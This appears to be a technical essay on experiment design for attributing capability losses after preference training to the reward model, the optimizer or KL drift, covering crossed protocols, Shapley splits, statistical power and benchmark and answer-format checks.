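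These studies mostly measured gains in mathematics. None used random rewards to explain a loss after preference training, so using them that way is a proposal. Suppose PPO with a learned reward model lowers a benchmark score by 10 points, and PPO with random rewards, starting from the same model and using the same prompts, lowers it by 6. The content of the reward would then account for 4 of the 10 points, and the rest of the procedure for the other 6.

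Coin tosses are a poor match for a learned reward, which gives scores on a continuous scale. A closer control would shuffle the reward model's own scores among the answers to each prompt. This would preserve the average and spread of the scores for each prompt and remove only the link between an answer and its score. Each version would also need several runs, because results can vary widely between them. Among eight runs of the OLMo copy that gained 26.8 points on average, four ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain.

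Drift is harder to match, because updates from random rewards partly cancel while a learned reward keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. The placebo policy may therefore stay much closer to its starting point, and could show no capability loss even though the same optimizer causes forgetting once a consistent reward moves the policy further. Experimenters would have to report both policies' KL divergence from the starting point and treat a harmless placebo run at low KL as weak evidence about the optimizer.

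## How to design an experiment that separates the causes

Each of the designs met so far can isolate some causes of a capability cost but leaves others mixed.

| Design | Varies | Holds fixed | Can isolate | Leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, several remedies (OpenLLaMA) | update method, training length | reward model, starting model | losses that a different update method avoids | pursuit of the reward and drift |
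| Known gold reward (Gao and colleagues) | reward model's size and data | optimizer, gold score | departures from the gold score | errors that both scores share |
| PPO against DPO (Tülu 2) | algorithm | comparisons, starting model | total effect of switching algorithm | reward learning, fresh answers, drift |
| Many reward models (RewardBench 2) | reward model | PPO recipe, prompts, starting model | total effect of switching reward model | direction and scale of the reward |
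| Best-of-N | choice among samples | policy's weights | bad rankings of the policy's usual answers | annotators' tastes and reward model errors |
| Squeezed rewards (Razin and colleagues) | spread of the scores | ranking, optimizer | slow training caused by low variance | slow training and any later capability cost |
| One repair at a time (length, confidence) | reward model or PPO settings | the other of the two | the source of a habit | interactions between the two |
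| Tests after each stage (Olmo 3) | training stage | model family | the stage where a loss appears | data, objective and optimizer within a stage |
| Exact reward (*RL's Razor*) | training method | starting model, prompts | forgetting without a learned reward | task and reward, if compared with chat training |
| Random reward | link between answers and scores | starting model, prompts, optimizer | effects of the procedure itself | procedure and distance drifted |

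The GSM8K experiment that crossed two rewards (a rule and a judge) with three optimizer settings comes closest to fully separating the causes. But it tested only the skill it trained, so it could not detect forgetting of other skills.

Most of the other designs change one thing at a time. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the weakness of this approach in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, a study of software agents. If two components help only when combined, adding or removing either one alone won't reveal it. The same is true of components that do harm only when combined, such as a faulty reward model and an optimizer that exploits it, so experimenters have to run every reward with every optimizer.

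### A crossed protocol

The experiment proposed here uses one starting model and one set of training prompts, and crosses three things:

- three rewards: learned, trusted and random
- two optimizers, such as PPO and GRPO
- four KL coefficients, each about three times the one before

This gives 24 combinations, or cells. The prompts must be ones whose answers can be graded with a trusted score, such as mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check. Experimenters can create the random reward by shuffling the learned reward model's scores among the answers to each prompt.

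If people labelled the reward model's training comparisons, the difference between results with the learned and trusted rewards reflects the annotators' tastes as well as the reward model's mistakes. It reflects only the mistakes if the trusted score was used to pick the preferred response in each comparison. A team that has the resources to test a fourth reward could train one reward model on each kind of label and estimate the annotators' contribution from the difference between the two sets of results.

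Ordinary DPO is a poor choice for the second optimizer because it doesn't take a separate reward. Online DPO would work, since any of the three rewards can be used to rank two answers sampled from the policy.

Each optimizer should get the same amount of tuning before the main runs. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new optimizer with PPO using settings that earlier work had tuned for PPO, so the new method may have been at a disadvantage. Experimenters should then keep each optimizer's learning rate and other settings the same for all three rewards. Retuning for each reward would instead measure how much damage each reward does at its best settings, which is also useful to know.

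To put the rewards on a common scale, experimenters can sample several answers to each prompt from the starting model, measure how widely each reward's scores spread within a prompt, and divide that reward's scores by its average spread. They should calculate each average once and keep it fixed during training.

GRPO complicates this because it divides rewards by their spread again within every group of answers. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this adjustment depends on the sampled answers and the current policy, so it differs between prompts. With a right-or-wrong reward, the division doubles the training signal on a prompt where half the answers are right and multiplies it by 4.1 on a prompt where one in 16 is right. The KL penalty stays the same, so relative to the reward, it is about half as strong on the harder prompt as on the easier one.

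A simple solution is to subtract the group's mean reward, as GRPO normally does, but not divide by the group's standard deviation. The KL coefficients then need retuning, because removing the division without lowering β can let the KL penalty outweigh the reward. *Plan-R1* (2025), a study of driving plans, points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the usual division at least doubles them. Weng and colleagues trained their policies without the division, using rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that removing it made answers more varied when the reward came from a learned model. The experiment's results would apply to this version of GRPO, but perhaps not to the common one.

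During training, experimenters should save checkpoints at steps they chose in advance and keep all of them, including any after a collapse. For each checkpoint, they need the training reward, the trusted reward, the benchmark scores, and the KL divergence on both training and benchmark prompts. Running best-of-N on the starting model with each reward shows the effect of selecting outputs by that reward without changing any weights.

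### Comparing at equal β and at equal drift

Comparing only final checkpoints can confuse the effect of the optimizer with the effect of how far the policy moved. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), GRPO ended 2.1 times as far from the reference policy as PPO on one preference task. PPO's drift levelled off at a KL of about 0.43, while GRPO's kept growing. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* avoided this problem by varying the KL coefficient for both optimizers and plotting reward against KL. The two curves were almost the same. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) likewise compares methods under the same KL limit.

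A plot of capability cost against KL, with β marked on each point, allows both comparisons. They can give very different answers.

Suppose that capability falls by half a point for each unit of KL, whatever the direction of drift. With the trusted reward, the policy settles at a KL of 4 and loses 2 points. At the same β, faults in the learned reward push the policy to a KL of 12, and it loses 6 points. The difference is 4 points at equal β but zero at equal KL, even though the learned reward caused all the extra drift and therefore all the extra loss.

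Statisticians call a variable like KL a mediator, because the cause acts through it. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on causal analysis software, gives an example in which an analyst holds a mediator fixed and precisely estimates an effect as zero when its true size is 10. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls the effect that remains after fixing the mediator the controlled direct effect. In preference training, this is how much more damage one reward model does than another when both policies have drifted equally far. It is worth measuring, but it leaves out any damage that the reward model does by causing more drift.

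It is safer to match the runs by tuning β separately so that each reaches the target KL after the same number of steps. The experimenters then control the drift themselves, although the runs now differ in β. Picking a checkpoint with a KL of 4 from each run is easiest, but one may come from step 100 and the other from step 300. An unstable run could also have both unusual drift and unusual damage. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that comparing cases that happen to share a value of something the treatment affects generally has no causal interpretation.

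### Splitting the cost between two causes

The following capability costs are invented. They are in benchmark points, with β the same in all four cells.

| | PPO | Second optimizer | Effect of the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusted reward | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of the reward model | 4 | 2 | |

The reward model adds 4 points under PPO and 2 under the second optimizer. PPO adds 3 points with the learned reward and 1 with the trusted reward. The interaction is the difference between the two reward model effects:

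interaction = (6 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 2

The two optimizer effects differ by the same amount.

Replacing both the learned reward and PPO would reduce the capability cost from 6 points to 1. Each change's apparent share of that 5-point improvement depends on which is made first. Changing the reward first reduces the cost by 4 points, and then changing the optimizer reduces it by 1. In the opposite order, changing the optimizer reduces it by 3 and changing the reward by 2. Averaging the two orders attributes 3 points to the reward model and 2 to the optimizer. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, splits the interaction equally between the two causes.

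The last point of the capability drop remains in every cell. It may come from the prompts or from updating the model at all, and the random-reward runs can help tell which.

The reward model accounts for 4 points of PPO's 6-point capability loss if the developer keeps PPO, 2 points if the developer has already replaced it, and 3 points on average. A paper that reports only the average leaves out the figures most useful to a developer who can change only the reward model or only the optimizer.

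Whether there is an interaction also depends on whether the effects are compared as differences or as ratios. In this example, the learned reward triples the drop in capability under both optimizers (from 2 to 6 and from 1 to 3), so the differences show an interaction (4 versus 2) but the ratios don't. Reporting all four values lets readers do either calculation.

### How many questions

The example is tidy because it has no noise. For a benchmark with right-or-wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of independent questions. With 1,000 questions and 60% accuracy, this is about 1.5 points for one cell. If each cell used different questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points for a difference between two cells and 3.1 for the interaction, which combines four. (The reference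 policy's score cancels out of both.)

A 2-point interaction would be too small to distinguish from that noise. Detecting it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level would take about 19,000 questions per cell.

Using the same questions in every cell reduces the noise, because a question that is hard for one policy tends to be hard for the others. Experimenters calculate the interaction for each question and then average the results. If the scores in every pair of cells have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 3.1 points to 2.2. With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for policies with the same starting model, it falls to 1.4.

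Averaging several sampled answers to each question reduces the standard error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 questions. Two models have to differ by about 11 points to pass a significance test with separate questions, 8 points with shared questions, and 2 to 4 points with shared questions and averaged answers. A similar reduction would bring the standard error of the interaction down to between 0.5 and 1 point. Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature instead, because this changes the model's behavior and can make the differences between questions larger.

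Questions about the same passage are not independent, but the simple formula for the standard error assumes they are. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, that formula gave 0.44 points, while Miller found a true standard error of 1.34. This matters here because DROP is one of the benchmarks on which InstructGPT got worse.

A design with 24 cells also allows 276 pairwise comparisons, and about 14 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance if all the policies were equally capable. *evalci* (2026), a software library, corrects for this across all pairs, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two models. Naming the few contrasts of interest before training is simpler and preserves more statistical power.

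### How many training runs

More test questions can't compensate for too few training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which set some initial weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculated that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs per condition, and a 3.2-point effect about 40.

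Other projects have found less variation. Three reinforcement learning runs from one starting model in *MLToolBench* (2026) had a standard deviation of about 1 point. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one, on code, was 6.9 points.

For the invented example, assume that the benchmark has enough questions to make noise from the questions negligible. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, detecting the 2-point interaction 80% of the time takes about eight runs in each of the four cells. With the 4.4-point standard deviation from the Greek experiment, it takes about 150 runs per cell, which is more than most teams can run. A few pilot runs with different seeds should therefore come before deciding the size of the experiment.

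Estimating an average effect takes fewer runs than estimating the interaction. The reward model's effect, averaged over both optimizers, has half the standard error of the interaction, and in the example it is also larger, at 3 points. Every run contributes to both the reward comparison and the optimizer comparison.

A practical plan would be to do two runs in each of the 24 cells, then six more in each of the four most important cells, for a total of 72 runs. The experimenters should choose those four cells before seeing any benchmark scores.

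Ho and colleagues halved the number of runs by testing eight of the 16 combinations of four on-or-off components. They chose the eight so that no component's own effect was mixed with a two-way interaction, although the two-way interactions were then mixed with each other. This design could help a team decide which training settings matter, but every reward still needs to be tested with every optimizer.

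*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of small game-playing and robot-control agents, is a good model for the analysis. The researchers had a language model write five reward functions for each of four tasks. They trained an agent with PPO on every combination of the five functions and five random seeds, 25 runs per task, and divided the variation in results between reward function and seed. The tasks were DoorKey, where the agent fetches a key to open a door; KeyCorridor, where it searches a corridor; Reacher, where it controls a simulated arm; and Hopper, where it controls a simulated one-legged robot.

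| Task | Reward function | Random seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

Before crossing seeds with reward functions, they had tried a method that takes fewer runs, varying the seed with one reward function and then varying the reward function with one seed. On the two robot tasks, that method put the seed's share at 276% and 440%, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 100%. The result depended too much on the one function and one seed they had held fixed.

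Even the crossed estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the reward function's share ran from 66% to 100% on DoorKey and from 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor. Each combination also had only one run, so the remaining variance mixes interaction with ordinary noise. An experiment on language models would need at least two runs per combination to separate the two. Developers would also want to compare its specific reward models and optimizers, so differences in points would be more informative than shares of variance.

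*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests three further checks. The first is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model and should find no difference. The second is a positive control, a model with a known change that the test should detect. Here that could be a policy trained on reversed preferences, since one such policy lost 16 points in the RewardBench 2 experiments. The third is to state in advance how small a difference counts as no difference, so that nobody mistakes a noisy result for evidence of no capability cost. The paper also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

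### Benchmarks for different kinds of loss

No single score covers every loss described so far, so the experiment needs several tests. Each has its own source of error.

| Possible loss | Suitable test | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond | answer format |
| Long-form reasoning | recent competition mathematics, newly generated problems | too few questions, answers cut short |
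| Following exact instructions | IFBench | constraints the policy practiced in training |
| Calibration | stated confidence on questions of mixed difficulty | lower confidence on every answer |
| Variety of solutions | pass@k on code or free-form mathematics | lucky guesses |
| Reading comprehension | DROP | wordy answers, shared passages |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA-Diamond has expert-level science questions, and IFBench is a newer and harder alternative to IFEval.

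Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are near its apparent ceiling and too close together to tell the models apart. The study found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and those written by experts were less likely. Keeping the test questions private made little difference.

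Their definition concerns the best models, but an experiment on capability costs depends more on the starting model's score. A model that starts at 3% can lose at most 3 points, while the ability of one that starts at 97% may fall a long way before it fails easy questions. A starting score of roughly 40% to 80% leaves room for change in both directions. Three of the four models that Weng and colleagues trained started at 83% to 85% on IFEval but 29% to 51% on IFBench, so IFBench is usually the better choice for models like these.

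Hard competition problems leave more room for scores to change, but there are often too few of them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, without retraining, on small mathematics benchmarks such as AIME and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Pooling several recent competitions and sampling many answers to each problem makes the average much steadier.

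Recent or newly generated questions also reduce contamination. If the starting model memorized a benchmark's answers, a lower score after training may reflect the loss of those answers rather than a loss of skill.

Pass@k needs a task with many possible answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k works well for code because programs have to pass tests. But random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99% on multiple-choice questions with four options. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that sampling settings also change pass@k, so every policy should be sampled with the same settings, preferably at more than one temperature.

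Experimenters often have to use a language-model judge to measure chat quality. Since these judges tend to favor long answers, experimenters should report answer lengths and compare answers of similar length. When a program could check the answer, they shouldn't count a judge's preference towards the capability cost.

A model's saved answers may contain information that its scores don't capture. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a language model judge compared pairs of correct solutions to easy problems to predict how well the models that wrote them would do on harder ones. Its error was about a fifth as large as that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Preference training is meant to change how a model writes, so a judge could similarly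 mistake a new style for a change in ability.

### Telling lost ability from changed behavior

Some apparent losses and gains in capability come from the program that extracts the answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models trained with exact rewards on mathematics and then tested on multiple-choice questions from other fields. In one example, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that accepted only boxed answers marked the base model wrong.

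On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, that program reported a gain of 30.6 points, while a program that accepted either form measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same answers. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, almost none of the reported gain came from format.

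The same error could create a false capability cost if preference training taught a policy to stop using the box. Experimenters can correct for this without any new training by scoring every policy's stored answers again with two programs. One should accept any clearly stated answer, and the other should accept only answers in the requested format. If only the strict score falls, the policy has become worse at following the format but not at answering the questions. Both programs should count unreadable answers as wrong, because skipping them could raise a policy's accuracy by dropping hard questions.

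The reward can also affect format errors. In the Greek experiment, reinforcement learning with exact rewards cut the share of answers that missed the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards left it about the same. A real difference between learned and trusted rewards on a benchmark that grades format strictly could therefore have little to do with reasoning.

Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers. If a policy that was right 60% of the time starts refusing a random 5% of questions and answers the rest as well as before, its score falls by 3 points, which is as large as some of the effects in the invented example. Sorting answers into right, wrong, refused, unreadable and cut off at the length limit makes this kind of loss easy to see.

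Finally, experimenters can test whether a better prompt restores the skill. They might add a few worked examples, ask for step-by-step working, or ask for the answer alone. The starting model has to get the same prompts, because it may improve too. Suppose the starting model scores 60% with the ordinary prompt and 62% with worked examples, while the trained policy scores 54% and 61%. The gap is then 6 points with the ordinary prompt but only 1 point with the examples, so most of the loss comes from the policy's default behavior. If no reasonable prompt closes the gap, a loss of ability becomes more likely, though a short round of retraining might still restore it.
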